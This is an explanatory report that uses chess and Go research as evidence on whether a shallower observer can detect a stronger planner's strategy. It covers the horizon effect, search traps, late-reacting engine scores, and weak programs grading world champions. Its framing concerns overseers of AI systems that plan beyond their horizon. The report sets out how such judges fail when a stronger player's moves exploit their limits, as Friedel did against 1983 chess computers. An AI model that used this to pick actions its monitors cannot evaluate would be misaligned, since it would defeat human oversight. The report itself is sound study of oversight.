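# Evidence from games on detecting strategies beyond the observer's search horizon

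## How game programs look ahead, and what lies past the search horizon

A search horizon is the depth at which a game player, human or program, stops examining moves and instead estimates which side is better off. Every chess and Go player has one, because nobody can work out either game to its end. A stronger player usually looks further ahead than a weaker one, or estimates better, and so may be preparing something that the weaker player's search has not reached. Chess, Go, checkers, poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy offer some evidence on whether the weaker side, or a weaker onlooker, can recognise such a plan in time. This matters in practice because people and programs that check the conduct of AI systems may have to check systems that plan further ahead than they do.

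In this report, "the observer" means whoever is trying to recognise the plan. What an observer can miss depends on how lookahead works, which is easiest to see in programs because a programmer has to write down every step.

### Plies, trees and estimates

Programmers count lookahead in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a White move and Black's reply make two. According to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), the word was introduced in 1959 by Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned. The possible continuations form a game tree. The present position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which branches again.

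The tree of possible moves grows very fast. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which most early chess programs drew on, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. That makes roughly a thousand ways to play one move for each side, and 10^120 continuations for a game of 40 moves each. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

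Because the search has to stop early, the program needs an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without searching further. Shannon's sample function gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracted the opponent's total. It took off half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king counted for 200, so that no other gain could outweigh checkmate. On this scale, +1 means that White is about a pawn ahead, and −3 means that White is a knight or bishop down.

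Minimax search applies the estimate to the positions at the end of the tree and assumes that White picks the move that leads to the highest score and Black the move that leads to the lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions to score. If Black replies as well as possible, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the move worth +1, even if another branch contains a higher score that Black would never allow. If f(i, j) is the estimate after White's move i and Black's reply j, White chooses the i that achieves max_i min_j f(i, j). A four-ply search nests a second max-min step inside the first.

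If every position has W moves, a full search to depth D scores W^D final positions. At Marsland's figure of 35 moves per position, a four-ply search scores about 1.5 million. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number without changing the answer. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already scored, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it tries the best move first in every position, it scores only 2,449 final positions by Marsland's formula.

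Chess programs and human players search some lines more deeply than others. *General terms*, by the developers of the leading chess program Stockfish, states that the depth the program displays has "no simple connection" to the depth it searches, because it extends some lines and cuts others short. Human search is also uneven. Shannon cites an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, looked at 44 positions along sixteen lines, the shortest one ply long and the longest nine. Calling one player "four plies deeper" than another is therefore a simplification, unless an experimenter has fixed both depths.

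### Searching by sample

Minimax did poorly at Go. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, and also Coulom, proposed Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the tree rather than covering it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2021 review by Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, divides each round into four steps. First, the program moves down the part of the tree it has stored, choosing a move at each position. When it leaves the stored part, it adds a new position. From there it runs a playout, a quick continuation that in the basic method consists of random moves to the end of the game. Finally, it uses the result to update the average score of every move on the path. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average.

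The choice on the way down usually follows one formula. In position s the program picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the move's average result so far, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts trials of the move, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with few trials behind them, and it shrinks as the trials add up. The tree therefore grows lopsided, deep along promising lines and thin elsewhere. In Go this took programs from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one.

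Monte Carlo tree search also changed what a program can miss. Minimax tries every move because, as Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, a seemingly harmless move may conceal a deep attack. A plain minimax program therefore misses no forced loss of material within its search depth. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out, so it has no such guarantee and may not try a refutation two plies away for some time. Świechowski and colleagues report that this makes chess-like games, with their many tactical traps, hard for the method, because a move can score well until the search settles on the one reply that refutes it.

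Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the playout with a neural network's estimate of the final result. Their program, AlphaZero, examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still lost none of their 100 games, so the amount a program searches is evidently a poor guide to its strength.

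Elo ratings measure players' strength from their results. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and 400 points gives 0.92. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 20, beating someone rated 200 points higher earns about 15 points. A higher rating may come from deeper search or from better estimates, and the rating does not distinguish between them.

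### The horizon effect

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that stops the search. For example, in an invented position scored only by material, a White knight can take an unguarded pawn, but Black can then attack the knight, which has no safe square.

```
White's knight takes the pawn
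└─ Black attacks the knight              +1   (2 plies)
   ├─ White makes a quiet move
   │  └─ Black takes the knight          −2   (4 plies)
   └─ White's bishop takes a bishop
      └─ Black takes back                +1   (4 plies)
         └─ White makes a quiet move
            └─ Black takes the knight    −2   (6 plies)
```

If White leaves the pawn alone, Black guards it and the score stays at 0. A two-ply search compares +1 with 0 and takes the pawn. If we ignore the bishops for now, a four-ply search reaches the capture of the knight, which leaves White with one point gained and three lost. It compares −2 with 0 and leaves the pawn alone.

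With the bishops on the board, White can exchange them at plies three and four, which leaves the material balance unchanged and delays the loss of the knight to ply six. White chooses between the branches at ply three, so the four-ply search returns +1 and White takes the pawn, the same blunder that the two-ply search made. The count is also +1 if Black takes the knight at ply four instead of recapturing.

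White loses little in an even exchange. A program does more damage when it sacrifices material to delay a loss, because once the loss is past the search horizon, any smaller sacrifice scores as a saving. Berliner (1974) wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* that for such a program "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". Marsland gives a position in which even an eight-ply search might show Black saving the queen by giving up four pawns, although Black loses the queen anyway.

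Berliner also described the opposite error, the positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early or counts one that will not last. In one of his examples, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it off with a pawn move. If White first exchanges pawns and rooks, the knight reaches the square on the last ply of a five-ply search. The pawn move then falls outside the search, and the program counts the square as won.

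### What quiescence search repairs

Shannon had already seen that an evaluation function means little in the middle of a series of captures. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, White appears to be a queen ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move. Quiescence search deals with this by following a few kinds of forceful move past the horizon, in the simplest version only captures, and evaluating the position once it is quiet. Under the usual rule, as Berliner describes it, the program tries all sequences of captures and accepts the result if it improves matters for the side that starts them.

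That rule doesn't save the knight in the tree above. At the two-ply horizon it is White's turn, White has no capture that improves on +1, and Black's capture comes one ply later. In Berliner's best-known example, a program playing White fails in a similar way. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop, and the program searches three plies, then considers only captures. It sees that if the bishop retreats immediately, a pawn advance will shut it in. So it first offers a pawn in the centre, which Black takes, and then retreats the bishop. Those moves use up the three plies. The quiescence search never tries the pawn advance that traps the bishop, because it is not a capture, so the program scores the bishop as saved. A move later the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves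 in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Programmers can include more kinds of move in the quiescence search, but the search then takes longer. In 1991, Marsland still found quiescence search weak on forks (one piece attacking two) and on threats of mate. Another remedy was to search the preferred line two plies further before accepting it. This reveals threats that take one move to carry out but misses those that take two, and Berliner concluded that merely shifting the horizon could not solve the problem. In his experience, a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, while the best programs of 1974 managed about five.

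A better evaluation function can help even if the program searches no deeper. Shannon meant his to cover advantages that last beyond the lines a program calculates, and Silver and colleagues list trapped pieces among Stockfish's handcrafted features. A penalty for a knight with no retreat would lower the +1 in the tree, perhaps by enough that the program would leave the knight where it is, though it still would not have found the line that loses the knight.

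Opponents learned to exploit the horizon effect. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, recalls a lost endgame that he used in 1983 to test commercial chess computers. White can take a stranded knight at once, but then Black's king advances up the board and wins. Friedel, playing White, moved away from the knight instead. The machine calculated that the winning king march would now lose the knight, so it gave up a pawn to postpone that loss, then a second soon afterwards, and had to settle for a draw. Modern engines no longer make such mistakes. In another of his old positions, Friedel could not make one go wrong even at a thousandth of a second per move. The trick worked because he knew roughly where the machine's search stopped. A stronger player who knows this about any observer can do the same.

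### What an observer might be asked to do

Suppose that in the invented position Black left the pawn unguarded on purpose. An observer might attempt four tasks. It might try to predict Black's next move, and could succeed with no understanding, since attacking a knight is ordinary. It might notice danger, because the pawn looks too easy to take or the knight seems short of squares, but be unable to say what will happen. It might identify the plan, which requires giving the whole line from the bait to the loss of the knight. Or it might judge afterwards whether White was right to take the pawn. A two-ply search that fails at the first three tasks can still count the material correctly once the knight is gone. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, and studies of games often measure only one.

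It also matters whether the observer is playing. An opponent must reply, usually against the clock, so a warning is useful only if it comes while a good reply still exists. By the time a two-ply search finds the loss of the knight, White has already taken the pawn. A judge only has to grade the play, so it can wait for the outcome, go back over the game and mark the capture as a mistake without finding a better move. But a judge's errors may go uncorrected, whereas a player who misreads the position learns of the error by losing a piece.

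These differences lead to four views of the evidence. The most pessimistic is that an observer who searches less deeply notices the plan too late, often when already in a search trap, a position where the opponent can force a win within a stated number of moves. A second view is that a weaker judge can still grade stronger players, because recognising good play is easier than producing it. A third is that a weak player can choose well when stronger players propose moves and dispute them. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that we can learn little from games about overseeing AI systems, because games have fixed rules and clear results.

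## The view that a shallower observer notices the plan too late

Those who think the observer will notice the plan too late usually grant that the observer can know who is going to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used chess to argue this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and for either player he would guess whatever move looked best to him. He can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can predict that the friend driving will reach the airport without being able to predict each turn. Both predictions depend on knowing what the other person wants and that they are good at getting it.

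Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the reasoning behind this view. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, could play equally well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. As the gap in strength grows, the observer should become less sure of the moves and more sure of the result.

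The entry then describes RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast for any given turn is the same for both programs, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while the same move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed. A weak observer can therefore at least treat a stronger player's odd move as a warning, but can't tell from this what the danger is or how to answer it.

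In Yudkowsky's later story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player, Humman, loses to a visiting International Master. Humman doesn't see that he is losing until near the end, when the master takes his last rook, and he attributes the result to luck. The master tells him that for players at his level "only the current state of the board feels real". The story is not evidence, but it offers a stronger and more easily tested version of the pessimistic view, in which the loser may fail to recognise the plan even after the game.

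### Search traps

To test any of this, an experimenter needs a definition that a program can check. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, supplied one. Suppose that player p is to move in position s. The player is at risk if some legal move m leads to a position from which the opponent can force a win in k steps. The position after m is a level-k search trap for p. At level 3, the opponent has a move a₁ such that, whatever reply b₁ the player chooses, some move a₂ wins at once:

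∃ a₁ ∀ b₁ ∃ a₂ : a₂ wins the game

A level-5 trap adds one more reply and one more move. Levels here are counted in plies, as in the paper's experiments, although its formal definition counts only the opponent's moves. A minimax search needs k + 1 plies to find a level-k trap, one for the mistaken move and k for the forced win. An observer who searches four plies will find every trap up to level 3 but can miss those at level 5. The experiments were deliberately limited to low levels, because a forced win is no danger if the opponent cannot find it either.

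Researchers searched positions from 200 grandmaster chess games, taken after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies, for traps at levels 1, 3 and 5. After 47 plies, roughly 12 percent of the positions contained a trap. They thought such traps were highly unlikely in Go because one bad move seldom ends a game.

The 12 percent figure includes every position in which at least one legal move would have lost by force within five plies, even if no grandmaster would consider that move. Ramanujan and his coauthors also examined 200 games in which a program moved at random a third of the time. After 47 plies, as many as 15 percent of positions in those games had a shallow trap. If partly random play produces traps at least as often as grandmaster play does, an observer who finds one learns very little about whether the opponent planned it.

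They next checked whether Monte Carlo tree search would detect the traps. It scored each move from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a move into a trap should have scored close to −1. In a position with a level-1 trap, the search scored the losing move clearly lower than its preferred move, at −0.250 against −0.083. With a level-7 trap, the two scores were nearly the same, at +0.004 and +0.011.

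To test whether the search had simply not looked at the losing move often enough, the experimenters started it from the trap position and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 3 the score soon fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win after about five times minimax's effort. The search had looked far enough ahead, since in the level-5 trap it spent nearly 70 percent of its time on positions deeper than the win it was missing. An observer can evidently miss a short plan by looking too far along the wrong lines. Ramanujan and colleagues published these scores for only a handful of positions, though, so the scores are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it does.

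### Soft traps

Strong players seldom walk into a five-ply mate. More often they lose a piece, or end up with a position that slowly gets worse. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a paper they had presented in 2010, extended the definition to cover this. It uses an evaluation function h, scored here from the opponent's side, and a threshold Δ greater than zero. The position after a mistaken move is a soft level-k trap if the opponent can force, within k moves, a position s′ for which

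h(s′) ≥ h(s) + Δ

where s is the position the opponent starts from. If Δ is large enough, the advantage amounts to a win and the soft trap becomes an ordinary search trap.

To see how common soft traps are, the researchers ran a two-ply and an eight-ply minimax search through 50 complete grandmaster games. In 52 percent of the games, the two searches disagreed significantly at least once about the value of the best move. A grandmaster game has dozens of positions, so the rate per position may be far lower. The count also depends on how large a difference counts as significant, and some of the disagreements may have been over opportunities, not traps, that only the deeper search found. Still, an observer searching six plies less deeply than a competent search would have had a seriously wrong score at some point in about half the games.

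Missing short traps seems to be ruinous only against an opponent that also plays sensibly the rest of the time. In another experiment in the paper, Monte Carlo tree search, which misses such traps, played minimax programs that were given only the rules of chess. These programs found every forced win within their search depth and scored all other positions by playing one random game to the end. Monte Carlo tree search scored 94 percent against a four-ply opponent and 96 percent against a six-ply one. But when both sides used the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess, it was only about as strong as a two-ply search, even with 50,000 samples per move.

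No one seems to have published a repeat of either count with modern engines. *Depth of satisficing* (2015), an essay on how engines' scores change with depth, comes closest, with a remark that even engines may at first rate the move into a trap as the best available and then lower its value as they search further. Sampling search has also improved greatly. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero, which also samples, won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. The weakness found in the 2010 experiments therefore does not make sampling a poor method in general, though the match result does not show how many level-5 traps AlphaZero would miss.

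### Playing the line forward

The soft-trap paper also contains the best reply to the pessimistic view. In one experiment, an eight-ply search ranked every legal move in a typical position 31 plies into a grandmaster game, and methods that needed less computation were then tested against that ranking. The evaluation function alone and random playouts both did poorly, giving high ratings to some moves that the eight-ply search ranked among the worst. Playouts between two players who each searched two plies came close to the eight-ply ranking, especially for the best moves.

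In a second position, Black is in check, and a two-ply search moves the king to the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can hold this off for two moves by giving check with a bishop and then opening a way out for the rook. But White brings a rook to the same rank, and Black must give up queen and rook for White's queen, or lose more. An eight-ply search avoids this with a pawn move that stops White's advance. Playouts between two-ply players also chose the pawn move, although a two-ply search alone did not.

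Playouts can reveal more than a single search because each player searches again before every move, so the horizon moves forward with the game. After seven plies of play, a loss that was nine plies away is only two away, and even weak players see it. The observer can detect the loss without foreseeing it, by playing on until it happens and comparing the outcome with that of other moves.

This can fail if the weak players don't find the stronger side's moves. In the invented position from the previous section, where White's knight takes a pawn and can then be lost, a two-ply player moving for Black has no reason to attack the knight, because the capture comes one ply after its search ends. If it chooses at random among moves that look equal, some playouts will include the attack and the loss of the knight, which lowers the average score for taking the pawn and gives the observer some warning.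 But if a plan needs five or six moves that a weak player sees no point in, very few playouts will contain it. Ramanujan and colleagues showed the ranking for one position and the rescue in another, which is too little evidence to tell how often playouts would help against such a plan.

People use the method too. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler discusses a 2020 match between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela spent long stretches of the match moving its pieces back and forth, apparently to no purpose. Sadler appreciated this much better after playing Leela's side of similar endgames against another engine. However, he had a grandmaster's judgement, and he was not the one under attack.

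Playouts, which are random games played to the end, help an observer less when its estimates are already good. In *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), the DeepMind engineer Matthew Lai explains that early versions of AlphaGo, the company's Go program, used playouts during matches, but that AlphaZero's network judges positions well enough that playouts add nothing.

### Move 37

The best-known case of late recognition comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players traditionally consider that line too high for securing territory. *Move 37*, a web page about the game, quotes a live commentator who thought the move was a mistake. It also quotes Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten the previous year,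 who called it "not a human move". DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* later listed it among AlphaGo's "highly inventive winning moves".

The commentators were also unsure who was winning, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, although Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes something similar in the first game. Towards the end, the commentator Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank, called the game "very close", but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, knew that AlphaGo was winning. Lee soon resigned.

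The Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues* quotes Lee as saying after the second game that he had not felt ahead at any point. He had noticed the danger when stronger-than-average onlookers had not, but he had trouble finding a good reply and lost.

By Arbital's rule, the commentators should have taken move 37 as bad news for Lee. But strong players also make real mistakes, and in the fourth game the rule would have misled anyone who applied it to AlphaGo. Lee's move 78 threw the program off. In a tweet reported in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis put AlphaGo's mistake at move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances did not drop until around move 87, so in this case the eventual winner of the match noticed the problem late. In the fifth game AlphaGo made another early move that looked wrong. Even after AlphaGo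 won, Google's own match log, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), said only that the move "could have been a creative and effective new move".

None of this shows that AlphaGo planned the rest of the second game around move 37, or that the move decided the game. People remember the move because it looked absurd and AlphaGo won.

### Scores that change too late

Chess engines attach a score to each move, so a delay in recognising a plan is easier to date for an engine than for a commentator. The examples below come from three sources: Sadler's account of the 2020 match; glbchess64's *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (2020), written by a Leela supporter; and novacek's *AlphaZero vs the Drawn Evaluation*, an amateur's blog post. A positive score favours White.

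| Game | Loser | Loser's score | How things stood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero–Stockfish | Stockfish (Black) | +0.2 at move 38 | Stockfish was completely lost five moves later | novacek |
| Leela–Stockfish, game 14 | Stockfish (Black) | +0.7 at move 19 | Already lost, in glbchess64's judgement | glbchess64 |
| Stockfish–Leela, game 33 | Leela (Black) | +0.28 at move 32 | Stockfish's score was +3.77 | Sadler |
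| Stockfish–Leela, game 95 | Stockfish (White) | +0.66 at move 18 | Leela's score was +0.70, and Leela went on to win | Sadler |

Game 33 fits the pessimistic view best. Stockfish's score jumped to +1.81 when Leela moved a bishop on move 28, which Stockfish's analysis marked as the decisive error. Sadler later reviewed the game and could see that the position was dangerous, but found it "far from obvious" why it was lost. According to glbchess64, Leela's score first indicated a problem at move 35, about seven moves after the mistake and with Stockfish's score already above 7, and showed a lost game at move 38. Leela had not considered the strong rook move that Stockfish played on move 35.

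Sadler's *Anatomy of a blunder* describes a January 2021 game in which Leela was again late to detect a threat. Leela put its king on a vulnerable square at move 78. Stockfish's score rose to nearly a pawn on the next move, but Leela played its next two moves very quickly, apparently detecting nothing.

In game 95, by contrast, Stockfish had no hidden winning line to detect at move 18, or at least none that Leela had found. Sadler thought the game perhaps Leela's best of the match, but at that point Leela, playing Black, scored the position slightly in White's favour, as Stockfish did. Leela's score moved gradually towards zero and turned in Black's favour only at move 30. By about move 34 both programs scored Black as far ahead. Leela had chosen promising moves and worked out the win as it went along. An observer who waits to identify the stronger player's plan may therefore be waiting for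 a plan that the player has not yet formed.

An observer can search more positions than the planner and still notice the plan too late. Stockfish searched far more positions than AlphaZero, and its score was still wrong at move 38. More time can help. In another AlphaZero game, novacek ran a later version of Stockfish for a few minutes and got +0.4, in favour of the side that went on to lose. By the time he had finished writing up his analysis, the score had changed to −1.0, which favoured the eventual winner, but a player might already have moved by then.

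These games are a poor basis for estimating how often a losing engine notices the plan too late. DeepMind released 20 sample games from the 1,000-game match, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that Sadler chose them. Bloggers then pick out positions where the score was badly wrong, not games in which the loser's score fell in good time. Someone could compare both programs' scores at every move in all 29 decisive games of the 2020 match and report how far the loser lagged behind the winner, including the games with no lag.

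Sadler himself missed one of AlphaZero's plans at first but understood it later. In one of the games in *Game Changer*, he expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for a knight. Instead it gave away an advanced pawn that he considered one of its strongest assets, which took him "completely by surprise". Unlike Humman in Yudkowsky's story, he could go back over the game and explain how the move gave AlphaZero time to push its other pawns up the board and shut in Stockfish's king.

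### Wins too long to follow

Going back over a game does not always help an observer understand it. An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards, starting from all the checkmates, then adding the positions from which a player can reach one, and so on. With seven pieces on the board, some forced wins take more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can look up the best move at each step and still be unable to explain the purpose of most of them. The moves may have no purpose of the kind they are looking for, because the database records how far each position is from the end and nobody planned the moves.

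A grandmaster can also fail to see the plan in a game between two engines. The African Chess Confederation described one in which Stockfish and Leela seemed for a long time to be shuffling their pieces. Sadler, the grandmaster watching, could not tell what was happening, while both programs' scores kept rising in Stockfish's favour. On move 60 Leela opened the position with a pawn move that Stockfish had predicted, and lost. Leela's own score had shown the danger well before then.

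## The view that a weaker judge can still grade stronger players

An observer who can't follow a plan may still tell, over many games, which player is better. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, tested this by ranking the world chess champions with a program rated lower than many of them. They concluded that a program need not be stronger than the players it ranks. They argued that a weak judge gets many single moves wrong, but if its errors affect all players equally, they should largely cancel out over thousands of moves.

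### Ranking the champions

Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz, who won the first title match in 1886, to Vladimir Kramnik, who won the 2006 match. They used only games from title matches and skipped the first eleven moves, partly because recent champions benefit from a century of opening theory. They evaluated the play with Crafty, an open-source program rated about 2620.

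Crafty searched each position to 12 plies, followed by a quiescence search, and evaluated both its own preferred move and the champion's. A champion's score was the average difference between the two evaluations, in pawns:

score = (1/N) Σ | E_best − E_played |

A lower score is better. Guid and Bratko left out moves where both evaluations were more than two pawns from equality, because a player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one. The analysis ran on 36 computers for more than ten days.

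Guid's doctoral thesis, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (2010), gives the scores at 12 plies. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with 0.101, followed by Kramnik with 0.107, Anatoly Karpov with 0.127 and Garry Kasparov with 0.130. Bobby Fischer was eleventh with 0.154, and Max Euwe (0.173) and Steinitz (0.226) took the last two places. Crafty counted 1.3 percent of Capablanca's moves as blunders and 5.6 percent of Steinitz's.

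Many readers of the chess news site ChessBase thought Crafty was too weak to judge world champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, compared it to a tone-deaf judge choosing the greatest composer.

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) therefore checked how much the ranking depended on the strength of the judge by comparing Crafty's rankings at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Each extra ply makes a program stronger, so a ranking that holds from 2 plies to 12 would probably hold with a better program too. The scores tended to fall as the depth increased, but Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept their places. Even at two or three plies, when it would lose to any of these champions, Crafty ranked the players who stood out fairly well.

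Crafty could not tell all the champions apart. It was good at identifying the best and worst of them but poor at ranking those in between. The number of positions analyzed ranged from about 600 for Fischer to more than 5,000 each for Karpov and Mikhail Botvinnik. For each champion, the researchers drew 30 random samples of 50 positions and compared the average scores, correcting for multiple comparisons. They found a significant difference in 48 of the 91 pairs of players, and in 23 of those 48 the better player was Capablanca or Kramnik.

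Guid and Bratko (2011) then added three stronger programs as judges: Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. The test used at least 1,000 positions each from Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, and more than 20,000 from the other champions as a group. At every search depth, all four programs ranked Capablanca first, then the group, then Euwe, then Steinitz.

They also repeated the full ranking with Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of its day, at depths up to 10 plies. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko's summary for ChessBase, describes the results as very similar to Crafty's. Capablanca and Kramnik were again at the top, and Euwe and Steinitz at the bottom. But Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov, reversing Crafty's order, and rated Fischer's play significantly better than Crafty had.

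This is the best evidence for their claim, because by 2011 the leading programs were stronger than any human player. A judge stronger than the champions ranked them in mostly the same order as a judge weaker than many of them. Fischer's rise in the ranking suggests that the weaker judge had underrated at least one player.

### How a weak judge can get the order right

Guid and Bratko explained the result in a letter that ChessBase printed below Riis's review. They imagined three players who find the best move in 90, 80 and 70 percent of positions, and a program that finds it in 70 percent. Each position also has ten inferior moves, all equally likely as mistakes, and the players and the program err independently. The program credits a player with the best move whenever they both choose the same move, even if it is a mistake. It would estimate the players' accuracy at 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 percent.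 These estimates are all too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the third player gains no advantage from being as strong as the program.

A simpler illustration, with invented numbers, shows what a weak judge costs. Suppose that every position offers two moves, one right and one wrong. The judge picks the right move with probability J and the player with probability P, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

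A = PJ + (1 − P)(1 − J) = (1 − J) + P(2J − 1)

The judge's rate of agreement with a player rises with the player's accuracy, P, whenever the judge's own accuracy, J, is above 0.5. A judge with J = 0.6 agrees with 58 percent of the moves of a player who is right 90 percent of the time, and with 54 percent of the moves of one who is right 70 percent of the time. The agreement rates rank the players correctly, but the 20-point gap between them shrinks to four.

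A small gap takes more positions to detect. Suppose we want it to be as large as two standard errors, so that the better player comes out ahead about 98 percent of the time. The number of positions needed from each player is then

n = 4 [ A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂) ] / (A₁ − A₂)²

| Judge's accuracy (J) | Agreement with 90% player | Agreement with 70% player | Positions needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
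| 1.0 | 90% | 70% | 30 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 62% | about 120 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 54% | about 1,230 |
| 0.55 | 54% | 52% | about 4,980 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

*Chess Performance Benchmarking*, a critical review of such methods by Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, estimates that an average 40-move game yields about 25 usable moves. At that rate, the judge with J = 0.6 needs about 50 games from each player, while a perfect judge needs one or two. If the better player was preparing a plan in one of those games, it will have been carried out long before the judge has seen enough games to grade the players.

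With more than two moves to choose from, the judge can be even weaker. In Guid and Bratko's model with N inferior moves, the judge only has to find the best move more often than 1 time in N + 1, the rate for choosing at random. This result depends on mistakes being spread evenly over the inferior moves. In real games, some wrong moves are much more tempting than others, so players and judges often make the same mistake.

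Studies of language models grading other models offer some support for the idea that a judge needs a minimum level of skill. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models each judged a tournament of debates between the same four models. Six judges produced identical rankings, while the weakest could not tell the debaters apart.

### When the judge's mistakes are the player's best moves

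The calculation above assumes that the judge and the player make mistakes independently. Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London and a former competitive player, thought this assumption was badly wrong for chess. In his view, the study measured which champion played most like Crafty. By the same method, Crafty would give itself a perfect score. It would also tend to rank programs rated above 2700 in reverse order, because stronger programs play less like it.

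Riis did not test the reverse ranking, and the formula predicts the correct order for programs whose mistakes are unrelated to Crafty's. His examples from human games are stronger evidence. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov played a decisive bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 plies, did not rank it among its 20 best moves and counted it as an error of more than two pawns. It also counted Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen, which Riis considered the only clear win, as an error of 0.41 pawns.

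Neither game came from a title match, so neither affected the ranking. But a small share of such moves would be enough to change it. Kasparov's average was 0.0285 of a pawn worse than Capablanca's. If Crafty wrongly counted a two-pawn loss on 1.4 percent of his moves, that alone would account for the gap.

The two-move illustration can show how the order gets reversed. Let a be the player's accuracy in positions that the judge gets right, and b the accuracy in positions that the judge gets wrong. The rate of agreement becomes

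A = Ja + (1 − J)(1 − b)

Every improvement in b now lowers the player's grade. Suppose the judge again has J = 0.6, and the 90 percent player is right in all the positions the judge gets wrong and in five-sixths of the others, which still averages 90 percent. This player agrees with the judge on only 50 percent of moves, while the 70 percent player, whose mistakes are independent of the judge's, still agrees on 54 percent. The judge therefore ranks the weaker player first, and grading more positions only makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

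A player who looks further ahead than the judge is likely to produce this pattern, because some of its best moves will have a point that the judge's search doesn't reach. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, found some evidence of it in the moves that people call brilliant. They trained a neural network to recognise these moves, and it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When a strong engine rated two moves equally, the network was more likely to label as brilliant the one that a weaker engine rated lower. People seem to use the word partly for moves that a weak judge would mark down. A player who knew the judge's limits could also seek out such moves, as Friedel did against the chess computers of 1983.

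Regan and colleagues described the same problem statistically. If we could check both the player and the judge against a better engine, the spread of the judge's scores would include a covariance term, which is zero only if the player's errors and the judge's errors are independent. They also objected that the champions' ranking changed with search depth, so there was no reason to treat the 12-ply version as final. Their other objection was that quiet players will tend to score better than those who steer the game into difficult positions where opponents go wrong, though the second approach may win more games. They accepted that the results might be nearly correct and that Capablanca's and Steinitz's places seemed established.

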